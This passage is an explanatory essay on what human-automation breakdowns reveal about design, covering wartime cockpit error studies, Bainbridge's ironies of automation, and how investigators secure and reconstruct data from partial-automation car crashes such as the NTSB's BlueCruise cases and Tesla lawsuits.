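# What failures of human-automation interaction reveal about system design

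## What a breakdown is and what it can show about a design

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people work with machines that do part of a task by themselves. It grew out of the aviation psychology of the 1940s and now covers cars, ships, power stations and hospital equipment as well as aircraft. Much of what its researchers know comes from accidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, because people then investigate in detail what the person did, what the machine did, and what the designers had expected of both.

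An operator is a person who uses or supervises an automated system, such as a ship's officer on watch while an autopilot steers. Automation is any device or program, such as an autopilot that holds an aircraft's altitude, that does work a person would otherwise do, including physical control, planning and problem solving. A breakdown is an event in which the operator and automation together fail at a task, whether or not any component is faulty. If a train overruns a platform because its driver was waiting for an automatic brake that does not act at that station, that is a breakdown even if the brake later passes every test.

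In partial automation, which the car industry calls Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road and take over when needed. On a motorway, the car keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead, but the driver still has to notice debris on the road.

Three more terms describe kinds of failure. A mode error is an action that would suit one state of the automation but is taken while it is in another, as when a driver briefly lets go of the wheel, believing that lane-keeping is on when only cruise control is. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its operator did not expect and cannot readily explain. In *Making Automation Work*, in Communications of the ACM, the design researcher Donald Norman gave the example of a cruise control that keeps a gap to the car in front. It can speed up as the driver leaves the highway, because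 there is no longer a car in front. Overreliance means using automation without adequate monitoring, or in conditions its designers did not intend, as when motorists follow a navigation system into oncoming traffic although a glance at the road would have shown the mistake. The terms overlap, since a driver surprised by the cruise control on the exit ramp was also overrelying on it if they were not watching.

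### Failing with every part in order

Nothing is broken in the exit ramp example. Suppose the driver has set the cruise control to 110 km/h but has been following a lorry at 80 for ten minutes. The driver steers onto the ramp, and the lorry continues along the highway. The sensor correctly detects no vehicle ahead, and the controller correctly raises the speed towards 110, even though the ramp bends.

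Suppose a car using adaptive cruise control takes a curved ramp too fast, after keeping a sensible speed without help for ten minutes. The sensor, controller and throttle would each pass a separate test, and the driver has done nothing unusual by relying on the system. The problem is how the design divides the work. The specification defines the right speed by the gap to the car ahead and the speed the driver set earlier. It leaves bends to the driver, who has to remember at the right moment that the system does not account for them. Testing the components separately cannot reveal this problem, because none of them is meant to detect ramps.

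David Woods, a professor of cognitive engineering at Ohio State University, told Communications of the ACM that the automation in the 2009 Washington Metro crash had worked as designed, but in a situation its engineers had not envisioned. He spoke before investigators had settled the cause, so his remark illustrates a general pattern but is not a finding about that crash.

### How "pilot error" became evidence about equipment

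The idea that an operator's mistake may be evidence about the equipment predates the computerised cockpit. During the Second World War, an unusual number of American aircraft, especially B-17 bombers, crashed on landing, although the aircraft were working as designed and the pilots were well trained. Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, describes how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis examined the cockpit instead of the pilots. The controls for the landing gear and the flaps (the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed) were side by side and nearly identical, and pilots under stress often retracted the gear when they meant to operate the flaps. Pilots of the C-47, a transport aircraft whose two controls were far apart and worked differently, did not make this mistake.

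That comparison is the main evidence, because the error varied with the cockpit. Chapanis fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever. According to Walsh, the confusion then almost disappeared, though she gives no counts.

Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, of the Aero Medical Laboratory at Wright Field in Ohio, then collected many such errors. In a study that began in December 1945, they asked Air Force pilots, in interviews, group sessions and writing, to describe in detail one error in using a cockpit control that they had made or seen someone else make. They wanted factual accounts of real flights, not opinions. Air & Space Forces Magazine (1947) published an article on the results, which covered 460 errors of six kinds.

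| Kind of error | What the pilot did | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Confused one control with another, or could not identify the right one | 229 | 50% |
| Adjustment | Moved a control too fast, too slowly, to the wrong position or in the wrong order | 83 | 18% |
| Forgetting | Failed to check, unlock or use a control at the proper time | 83 | 18% |
| Reversal | Moved a control in the opposite direction to the one needed | 27 | 6% |
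| Unintentional activation | Operated a control without noticing | 24 | 5% |
| Unable to reach | Could not get to a control, or had to look down into the cockpit to grasp it | 14 | 3% |

The largest group, 89 reports, involved pilots using the wrong lever on the throttle quadrant, the console that holds the throttle, propeller and fuel mixture controls. In a B-25 bomber the throttles were on the left of the console, but in a C-47 the propeller controls were on the left and the throttles were in the centre. One pilot who knew the B-25 was on final approach in a C-47, needed more power, and reached for the levers on the left. The engines sounded as if power were coming on, and he was far enough out to correct the mistake. In a B-25 the same movement would have been right. Fitts and Jones believed that pilots with thousands of hours might be even more prone to this error than novices when they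 changed to a new aircraft. That would count against treating the error as a sign of a poor pilot, but they offered no count of cases to support the belief.

In a grimmer account, a P-47 fighter pilot on his first combat mission from a base in Burma noticed his fuel pressure fluctuating. He tried everything except switching tanks until his flight leader told him to switch, but the engine still quit. He tried to land on a sand bar, hit the river bank and drowned. His colleagues pulled the aircraft out of the river and found the fuel selector halfway between the empty tank and the reserve, where it passed too little fuel to run the engine. The official verdict was "100 percent pilot error". The man who reported the case to the psychologists was not convinced, because the pilot evidently thought he had turned the selector all the way.

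For the fuel selector, Fitts and Jones proposed automatic fuel flow with a manual override or, failing that, a valve that could not come to rest between two tanks. To prevent pilots from confusing one control with another, they wanted the same pattern of controls in every aircraft, knobs with a different shape for each function, and a warning light inside the shut-down button of whichever engine had lost power. They also recommended that lowering the wheels take one step and that the flap lever click into a few fixed positions. To prevent errors of forgetting, they suggested making it impossible to advance the throttles for take-off while the flight controls were locked. They attributed more than half of all the errors, directly or indirectly, to the lack of uniformity between cockpits, and called that estimate conservative.

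Fitts and Jones also prepared a companion report, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), on 270 errors in reading instruments. In 36 of them, pilots misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet. Pilots with different levels of experience made the errors. Fitts and Jones thought good design could remove most of them, but only after much more research into what people need from a display.

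These data come from errors that volunteers remembered, so they leave out errors nobody noticed and flights on which the pilot took hold of the correct lever. The 50 per cent in the table is therefore a share of the accounts pilots gave, not the probability that a pilot will grab the wrong control. But dozens of people described the same slip with the same pair of levers, which individual carelessness explains poorly. The categories also apply fairly well outside aviation. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) used adapted versions of the original questions to study flying, driving and computer use, and found very similar control errors in cars and computers, though the categories for instrument reading fit less well.

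### What automation leaves to the operator

The pilots of 1947 moved most of the controls by hand. Automation now makes many of those movements, but it does not eliminate errors. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants but includes some examples from aircraft. She argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable tries to replace the operator with automation. The designer's own errors then become a source of operating problems, and the operator is left with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose those tasks because people are good at them, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

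In practice, automation leaves the operator two jobs, watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge discussed taking over first. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who was once expert and has since spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who must take over from automation in a hurry has no such time. The takeover also comes when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

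Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory work showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is not working. Managers can require the operator to keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the operator sees normal readings until the system can no longer compensate. It is also contradictory for a company to install a computer because it does the job better than a person, and then ask the person to check that it is doing the job properly.

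Her five-page paper is an argument supported by other people's experiments. She admitted that data on designers' errors were hard to get because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. Later work has supported her argument. Barry Strauch, who had worked at the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, borrowed her title for a 2017 tribute, *Ironies of Automation*. He pointed to an experiment in which Wickens and Kessel found that people detected system failures better when controlling the system by hand than when monitoring automation. He judged that the problems she raised were still unresolved after more than three decades.

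Her argument also changes how we should think about the operator's variability. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) observes that training, procedures, design and automation are all meant to suppress variation in human performance, although few of them would work without people who adapt. The same operator may well reach for the wrong lever one day and improvise a way out of an unforeseen failure the next.

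By the 1990s, researchers had many cases in which airline pilots and cockpit automation had got into difficulty together. Woods and Sarter, in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, proposed that these were failures of coordination between operators and automation, an alternative to blaming human error or too much automation. Pilot and autopilot act on the same aircraft, so the pilot needs to know what the autopilot is doing now, what it will do next and what would make it stop. The pilot's instructions to the autopilot must also mean what the pilot thinks they mean. The driver on the exit ramp didn't know what the automation would do next, and neither more steering skill nor a better sensor would have provided that knowledge.

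Woods and Sarter based the claim on their own studies of pilots and on surveys and incident data from other researchers. They saw the same patterns among physicians using computer-based equipment in critical care. They concluded that the difficulties were symptoms of a general problem in how people and machines cooperate, and that fixing each glitch separately would miss that problem. Their conclusion is a persuasive guide to where to look, but it is less useful for explaining a particular accident, because almost any accident involving a person and a machine can be described as poor coordination. The investigator still has to identify which information was missing and why.

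### From a breakdown to an assumption

If a design works only when the operator does a particular thing, and a breakdown shows that a competent operator in ordinary conditions did not do it, then the assumption that operators will do it needs testing.

The P-47's fuel system worked only if the pilot turned the selector fully to the new tank. A pilot who had flown well all mission did not turn it fully, but believed that he had. He was frightened and new to combat, which are ordinary conditions for a fighter aircraft. If a valve is safe only in the hands of a calm veteran, its designers have made an assumption about who will be flying, and that assumption can be tested too. The failure would not count against the design if he had been drunk, say, or had never learned where the selector was. An investigator therefore has to establish the pilot's competence and the conditions from evidence before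 drawing any conclusion about the valve.

The third step deliberately stops short of saying that the designer was at fault. Some people in the field do go that far. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, told Communications of the ACM that "there is no such thing as operator error". Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) are more careful. In *Behind Human Error*, they treat an erroneous action as a symptom and as the place where an investigation starts, and they open with a parable about merely shifting the blame. An operator types the wrong number and a machine blows up. Visitors explain that the managers and designers are responsible. The designers reply that they followed the rules of their profession, someone mentions hindsight bias (the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known), and the managers ask how anyone knows that the proposed fixes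 are worth the money. The visitors have no good answer. The criticism is fair, and it is a reason to test the assumption before anyone pays for a new design.

One case can establish that a failure path exists, meaning a sequence of steps by which this equipment and a competent person produce a bad result. The river accident proved that the selector could stop between tanks while the pilot believed he had switched. It could not show how often pilots made this error, which would require a count of the times they turned the selector correctly and a similar aircraft to compare with the P-47. It also could not show that a different valve would work better, since a new control may cause errors of its own.

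An investigation built on this reasoning runs in a fairly fixed order, since each step needs the results of the one before:

1. Secure the records before anyone overwrites or loses them.
2. Reconstruct what the operator and the automation did.
3. Infer what the operator understood at the time.
4. Identify the weakness in the design.
5. Trace the causes beyond the operator, into the organisations that built, approved and used the system.
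6. Judge how far the case generalises.
7. Change the design, and check that the change works.

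## Securing the recorded evidence

Few of the records an investigator has to secure come from devices designed for investigations. Phone companies log calls to bill for them, and homeowners put up cameras to deter burglars. Before relying on a record, the investigator needs to know what the device measures, how often, and what it leaves out.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes these limits for cars in unusual detail. It examines two 2024 crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, of Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. The car entries in the table describe those Fords, and other makes differ.

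| Source | What it holds | Rate and time span | Who can read it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, pedals, steering, seat belt, force of impact | 5 seconds before the crash, at 5 or 10 readings a second | Police and investigators | "No braking" fits a driver who saw nothing and one who froze |
| Driver-monitoring module | Where the software thinks the driver is looking, plus one photograph | 5 seconds before and 1 second after, at 5 readings a second | Ford, with a special tool from the supplier | Stores the software's judgement, which may be wrong |
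| Automation module | System status, objects detected, warnings, low-resolution images of the road | 2 seconds before and 3.8 seconds after, at 5 readings a second; one image a second | Ford, which decrypts it | Default values can look like measurements |
| Telematics, continuous | Speed, location, automation status, alerts | One reading a second on mapped highways | Ford | The data may stop minutes before the crash |
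| Telematics, event-based | Eyes on or off the road, alert status | Only when a value changes | Ford | Leaves out which object the driver looked at |
| Flight data recorder | Flight path, controls, engines, autopilot modes | At least 25 hours, from several readings a second to one every few seconds | Accident investigation agencies | A recorded value may differ from what the pilots' display showed |
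| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech, radio calls, cockpit sounds | 2 hours on many aircraft, 25 on newer ones | Accident investigation agencies | Silence may mean agreement or inattention |
| Phone records | Times and lengths of calls, times of texts | One entry per call or text | The phone company, under subpoena | Leaves out most other use of the phone |
| Video | Movement, lights, weather | Varies; many cameras record over old footage | Whoever owns the camera | Wrong clocks, poor resolution |
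| Physical traces | Tyre marks, damage, lamp filaments | Until traffic, weather or repairs remove them | Trained examiners | One trace may fit two explanations |
| Witnesses | What people saw, heard and did | As long as memory lasts | Any interviewer | Poor estimates of time and speed |

### Reading the records critically

The event data recorder is the easiest of the car's devices to read, and the police in both cities retrieved its data themselves. On the Fords, it also held two entries about automatic emergency braking, one for whether the driver had left it on and one for whether the car had requested it. Without the first, an investigator could not tell whether the driver had switched the system off or the system had detected nothing. Other cars in the same crashes yielded less data. A 1999 Honda was too old for anyone to download its data. A 2006 Toyota Prius held records of three events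 but not of the crash, because the recorder worked only with the ignition on.

A driver monitoring system uses a camera or other sensors to estimate whether the driver is attending to the road, and issues alerts. NTSB investigators had a test driver in a matching Ford look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, and the system classified him as looking at the windscreen. An "eyes on road" entry is therefore an output of software whose performance may be in question.

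The automation module's data needs similar care. When the Ford detected no vehicle within 150 metres, the module still recorded the type of vehicle ahead as "moving", the default value. Someone who read that column alone would think the car was tracking traffic. The module also logged the software's request for a collision warning, but not whether the warning reached the driver.

Recording devices sometimes fail. In the San Antonio crash, the automation module stored no data. Ford suggested a sudden loss of electrical power, but police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, and the NTSB never established the reason. Telematics, the data that a vehicle sends wirelessly to its manufacturer, supplied some of the missing information. One of Ford's telematics programmes had stopped five and a half minutes before the crash, but another had a last entry six seconds before it.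 By design, no device on the car recorded whether the driver was using the version of cruise control that follows speed limits.

Older kinds of evidence can also be missing or ambiguous. One of the Ford drivers had a second phone with an internet-based number, and Google, which owned the number, had supplied nothing in response to several subpoenas by the time the NTSB published its report. The hot filament of a lit bulb stretches in a collision, and the NTSB found such a stretch in a tail light of the Honda. A light was therefore on at impact, but the laboratory could not tell whether it was the brake light or the parking light. A witness who had swerved around the Honda remembered no lights, and she estimated that the crash came 5 to 15 seconds after her swerve.

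Records of the same crash can also differ on its time and the car's speed. The police report put the Philadelphia crash at 3:20 a.m., while the car's own data put it at 3:16. An investigator has to align the clocks before concluding that one event came before another. Ford's emergency-call system was set to announce an impact at 64 mph, but the airbag module recorded 72.4 mph (117 km/h). The NTSB thought the lower figure might be a reading from just after impact.

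Confident officials can mislead investigators as much as confused bystanders can. After a Tesla crashed and burned in Spring, Texas, in April 2021, a local constable said he was "100% certain" that nobody had been in the driver's seat (CleanTechnica, 2021). The NTSB (2021) found from steering wheel damage and event data recorder information that both the driver's and the passenger's seats were occupied. It had also tested a matching car on the same road, where the cruise control would engage but the automatic steering was not available (NTSB, 2021). Relying on the constable's account would have led investigators to investigate a car driving itself with nobody at the wheel.

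Aircraft investigators start from a better position, because the law requires airliners to carry recorders and specifies what they must record. In the United States that includes whether the autopilot is engaged and which mode it is in, which investigators need to know when looking for a mode error. The cockpit voice recorder is the weak point because it runs in a loop, recording over older audio. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the crew landed safely, but nobody cut the recorder's power in time to stop it from recording over the event. Later that year, Congress ordered an increase in recording length from 2 hours to 25.

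### What the law requires a car to record

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the US rule on event data recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, in 2006. The rule specifies what data a recorder must store if a car has one, but it does not require cars to have one. NHTSA estimates that 99.5 per cent of passenger vehicles of model year 2021 can store this data.

The original rule required 5 seconds of data from before the crash, at 2 readings a second. A car at 70 mph travels about 16 metres between readings, so a brief touch on the brake could go unrecorded. NHTSA's research found that 5 seconds was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvre when a car crashed at a junction or ran off the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (December 2024) raised the requirement to 20 seconds at 10 readings a second, which increased the number of readings for each quantity from about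 10 to about 200.

Manufacturers were to comply by September 2027, but they petitioned for more time. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published in May, now gives these dates:

| Date | Vehicles that must comply |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2028 | 25% of a manufacturer's new vehicles that have recorders |
| 1 September 2029 | 50% |
| 1 September 2030 | 75% |
| 1 September 2031 | 100% |
| 1 September 2032 | Small-volume and limited-line manufacturers |
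| 1 September 2033 | Vehicles built in several stages or altered before sale |

The argument over the delay was partly about electronics. A recorder holds its data in temporary memory and must write them to permanent memory after the impact, possibly after the car's electrical system has failed. Suppliers told NHTSA that recording 20 seconds of data might require larger capacitors, new circuit boards and new crash tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed little new software or memory, and that full compliance would now come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set. NHTSA accepted the industry's timetable and estimated that this would save $35.5 million to $89.8 million. The suppliers' concern about power is plausible, since Ford gave the same explanation for the blank module in San Antonio, but it is unclear why solving the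 problem should take until 2031.

Neither version of the rule requires a car to record anything about its automation. The NTSB first asked for such a requirement in 2017. NHTSA put a proposal on its agenda in the autumn of 2024 and dropped it in 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB asked again, this time for a record of when partial automation was available, when it was engaged or would not engage, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. The NTSB wrote that without Ford's help, neither its staff nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on in the two crashes.

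The European Union goes further. It has required event data recorders in new passenger car models since July 2022 and in all new passenger cars since July 2024. According to the NTSB, the recorders must store the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system for the 30 seconds before the trigger. The EU rules cover adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, which together amount to partial automation, though the rules do not mention it explicitly. EU law also bars the recorders from storing anything that identifies the individual car or its owner, which protects drivers and makes the data better suited to research than to establishing who did what in one crash.

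United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a different kind of device in Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in limited conditions and let drivers look away until the car prompts them to take over. The device, called a data storage system for automated driving, keeps a dated log of when the automation went on or off, when the driver overrode it and when it prompted the driver to take over. An event data recorder holds a few seconds of motion in fine detail, whereas this log covers months of use but does not record speed or braking in detail. A group within the engineering association IEEE urged NHTSA to adopt a standard for such devices because the devices distinguish human from machine operation. The UN regulation does not cover Level 2, where the two disputes below arose.

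### Katy: on, and overridden

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). The Next Web reported in *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* that he also said he had passed out. Within days a Tesla vice-president posted that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

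The NTSB published its preliminary report on 15 July. The fullest account of it was Covering Katy News's *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash*. Data recovered from the car showed that the driver overrode Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver assistance system, by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100 per cent. The car was doing more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit when it crashed. Security video showed it going straight on at an intersection where traffic must turn right.

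The data contradict the driver's claim less than the headlines suggested. The NTSB also found that he had engaged the system, as The Straits Times reported in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*. An investigator needs records of both engagement and pedal use, with synchronized timestamps, because the engagement record alone would have supported the driver and the pedal record alone would have supported Tesla.

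The pedal data do not show why the accelerator was fully pressed. The sensor would read 100 per cent whether the driver wanted to go faster, mistook the accelerator for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot down. The Next Web reported that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". These suggest that he may have wanted to go faster, but they are evidence only of what he thought of the system when he typed them. The video comes from a camera that Tesla does not control, so it can confirm the car's path and provide a check on its speed, though not the position of the pedal.

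The Next Web also went further than the NTSB when it summarised the agency as saying that the driver had caused the crash. The NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause, its formal statement of why an accident happened, and it describes the information on its case page, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), as preliminary and subject to change. Bloomberg News reported in *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* that the final report is due 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened. Meanwhile, the driver faces a manslaughter charge.

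### Key Largo: whether the data existed

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the two sides disagreed about whether any data existed, which had not been in dispute in Katy. In April 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 100 km/h and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as the Greek newspaper Ta Nea recounted in *Kαμπάνα σε Tesla* (2026).

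According to the plaintiffs, the car sent crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the impact and then deleted its own copy. They said Tesla told them it did not have the data. Years later, an expert working for them recovered the data from a chip in the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla acknowledged that a copy had been on its servers.

Tesla denied hiding anything. It said it had not believed it had the data, had handled the matter badly, and had no reason to conceal information that helped its defence. It maintained that the driver's foot was on the accelerator, overriding the cruise control, while he looked for his phone. The plaintiffs used the recovered data as evidence of what the car had detected before the impact.

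The jury had to decide about defects and warnings, so its verdict does not settle whether Tesla concealed the data or lost track of them. Either way, a manufacturer that says it has no data is reporting the result of a search, and an investigator should ask which servers the company searched and what the car was programmed to upload.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent at fault and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against it. Those figures come from 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek report. A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or reduce the punitive damages.

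The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that defects contributed to the crash and that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). So the appeal was then still undecided.

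### What to collect first

The evidence that disappears fastest is usually at the scene. In Philadelphia the police reopened the highway after about seven hours, and traffic then began to wear away the tyre marks. A driver's blood alcohol level falls by the hour. Witnesses talk to each other and read the news, so investigators should take their accounts early and separately. On an aircraft that has landed safely, somebody should cut the power to the cockpit voice recorder before doing almost anything else.

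Camera footage comes next, because many home and shop systems record over their oldest files within days or weeks. An investigator has to knock on doors to find out which cameras faced the road, and should note how far off each camera's clock is.

Investigators can wait a little longer to secure the data in the vehicle itself if nobody drives it or switches it on. Part 563 requires the event data recorder to lock its memory after the airbags deploy, but a later event can overwrite the record of a crash without airbag deployment. Data on automation computers is easier to lose, because these computers may write to their own memory when they start up and destroy a deleted file that was still recoverable. A specialist should therefore copy the memory before anyone powers the unit.

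Investigators should send requests to companies on the first day, though answers may take months. Phone companies and carmakers delete data on their own schedules, and a carmaker may not know that there has been a crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. A written demand should name the vehicle, the time of the crash and each kind of data the company must keep, including anything the car uploaded afterwards.

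Investigators generally need the manufacturer's help to read the driver-monitoring module, the automation module and the telematics, but the manufacturer's product may be part of the cause. They should therefore ask for the raw files as well as the decoded version, have an outside expert decode the raw files again where possible, and compare the result with the event data recorder's data and the video.

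## Reconstructing what the operator did: two crashes worked through

Once investigators have secured the records, they combine them into a single timeline. For the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB counted backwards from the impact and matched the time stamps in the telematics to those in the driver-monitoring module. Some entries have no time stamp. When an entry gives only a distance along the road, investigators divide it by the car's speed to get a time, so the result depends on both the survey and the speed reading. It helps to note the source of every entry, so that if a record turns out to be wrong, investigators can see which entries relied on it.

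### San Antonio: the last half minute

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving his Ford home from San Antonio to Houston on Interstate 10, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. At 9:48 p.m. the Ford hit the back of a Honda CR-V that was stopped in the centre lane, and the Honda's driver died.

| Time before impact | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 minutes | The driver leaves a friend's home and follows navigation directions to a charging station | His statement to police |
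| 25 to 26 minutes | He switches on the car | Airbag module |
| 15½ to 5½ minutes | The car changes several times between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise; two visual alerts tell him to hold the wheel, and he does so within 2 seconds | Continuous telematics |
| 29 seconds | A message and a chime tell him to look at the road | Event-based telematics |
| About 12 seconds | The Honda comes into view, 1,300 feet (400 metres) ahead | Road layout and recorded speed |
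| 8 seconds | A second message and chime tell him to look at the road | Event-based telematics |
| Last 5 seconds | His gaze alternates between the console screen and the windscreen | Driver-monitoring module |
| Last 5 seconds | No braking, no accelerator, no evasive steering | Airbag and driver-monitoring modules |
| Impact | The Ford is travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) | Airbag module |

Several of these entries support each other. The driver's estimate of when he set out roughly fits the airbag module's count of minutes since he switched on the car. Data from two modules indicate that nobody braked, and the marks on the road are consistent with this. The only tyre marks at the point of impact were two short ones of the kind that tyres leave when a collision presses them down.

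The second alert came 8 seconds before impact and followed at least 5 seconds of continuous looking away, so the driver had been looking away since at least 13 seconds before impact. The Honda came into view about 12 seconds before impact, so the system did not detect him looking at the road during the first four seconds in which he could have seen it. He presumably looked up soon after the chime, since the alerts would otherwise have become more urgent. The Honda was then still more than 550 feet away. No surviving record shows how long he looked.

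The NTSB also considered whether an attentive driver could have seen the Honda. Street lights lit all the lanes and the road was straight. A Chevrolet ahead of the Ford had changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda, which raised the possibility of a "cut-out" crash, in which the vehicle in front swerves away and reveals a stopped one. The NTSB rejected this explanation because the Ford's driver did not report seeing any vehicle ahead, and because the Chevrolet's driver put the time between her lane change and the crash at 5 seconds in her lowest estimate, which would have given an attentive driver about 550 feet of clear road.

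Whether the Honda's lights were on is less certain. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the Chevrolet's driver said that the tail or hazard lights were not on. In its final report, the NTSB says only that she did not remember any, and concludes, partly from police video, that at least some were probably lit. It also places the Honda's final position on the left shoulder instead of in the left lane. Reconstructions based on preliminary reports are likely to need similar corrections.

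### Why the system rated the driver attentive

BlueCruise's monitoring system treats a driver as distracted after they look away from the road for 5 seconds straight. It counts only the windscreen as the road, so looking at the instrument panel, console screen, side windows or footwells counts as looking away. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel when the 5 seconds run out, a message appears there, and a chime follows 3 seconds later. If the driver is looking anywhere else, the message and chime come at the same time. A driver who still does not look back at the road gets a continuous sound and an alert that can be felt. Eventually the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if the lane lines are not visible.

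The timer returns to zero whenever the system detects the driver looking forward, even in a single observation of 0.2 seconds. Drivers who get an alert while looking far from the road, such as at the floor, must look at the road for longer, but this exception did not apply in San Antonio.

The NTSB lists the driver's glances in order. Together they cover exactly the last 5 seconds, and the recorded speed gives the distance to the Honda at the start of each glance.

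| Glance begins, seconds before impact | Where he looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Console screen | 1.4 seconds | 550 feet |
| 3.6 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 390 feet |
| 3.2 | Console screen | 1.6 seconds | 350 feet |
| 1.6 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 180 feet |
| 1.2 | Console screen | 1.0 second | 130 feet |
| 0.2 | Road | 0.2 seconds | 20 feet |

His longest look at the screen lasted less than a third of the 5 seconds allowed, and each glance at the road restarted the count. The module also stored a separate assessment of distraction, based on his pattern of gaze over time, which also rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence. The system had applied its rule correctly, but he was about to hit a stationary car without braking.

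A driver could avoid every alert by repeatedly looking away for just under 5 seconds and then looking at the road for 0.2 seconds. Each cycle takes about 5.2 seconds, so this driver would watch the road for just under 4 per cent of the time, or 2.3 seconds in every minute. At 74.7 mph, the car would cover about 550 feet between glances. The San Antonio driver looked at the road for 20 per cent of his last 5 seconds, about five times as much as the rule required.

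### What a driver can take in at a glance

The NTSB cites three experiments that help show whether those glances could have been long enough. Wolfe and colleagues (2019) showed people brief clips of driving scenes, half of which contained a hazard. Younger people needed about 0.25 seconds to detect hazards with 80 per cent accuracy, and older people needed about 0.45 seconds. By those figures, a 0.4-second glance might have been enough to notice the Honda.

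But the people in that experiment had good reason to expect a hazard. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1 per cent of scenes, people missed 57 per cent of the sudden, obvious ones. A stopped car on a nearly empty motorway at night is much closer to those rare hazards. It may also be harder to spot than the hazards in the experiments, which included vehicles suddenly entering the lane, because a stationary car straight ahead does not move across the driver's view. The main sign that it has stopped is that its image grows, and the driver has to watch long enough to notice.

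Horrey and Wickens (2007) studied how looking away from the road affects a driver's response to hazards. In their simulator, a hazard occasionally appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision, but only after the driver had looked back at the road. Drivers took 2 seconds on average to respond after in-car glances longer than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after glances shorter than 1.1 seconds. They also had more collisions after the longer glances, and none after the shorter ones.

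Those drivers were steering by hand, so the result applies only roughly to BlueCruise. It does suggest that the length of the San Antonio driver's glances at the screen was not the whole problem. His glances lasted 1 to 1.6 seconds, and NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices allow up to 2 seconds for a single look away from the road. But the simulator drivers took 1.5 to 2 seconds to respond, and he never looked at the road for more than 0.4 seconds before turning back to the screen.

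The distances show when braking could no longer prevent the crash. Elsewhere in its report, the NTSB assumes hard braking at 1 g, which takes 0.2 seconds to build up. A car at 74.7 mph would need about 370 feet to stop if the driver took 1.5 seconds to respond. The driver's first forward glance in the table began at about 390 feet, so he might just have stopped if he had recognised the Honda then and kept looking. If he had taken 2 seconds to respond, he would have hit it at roughly 30 mph. By his next forward glance, at 180 feet, it was too late to stop, though a quick swerve might have prevented the crash.

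### What remains uncertain in San Antonio

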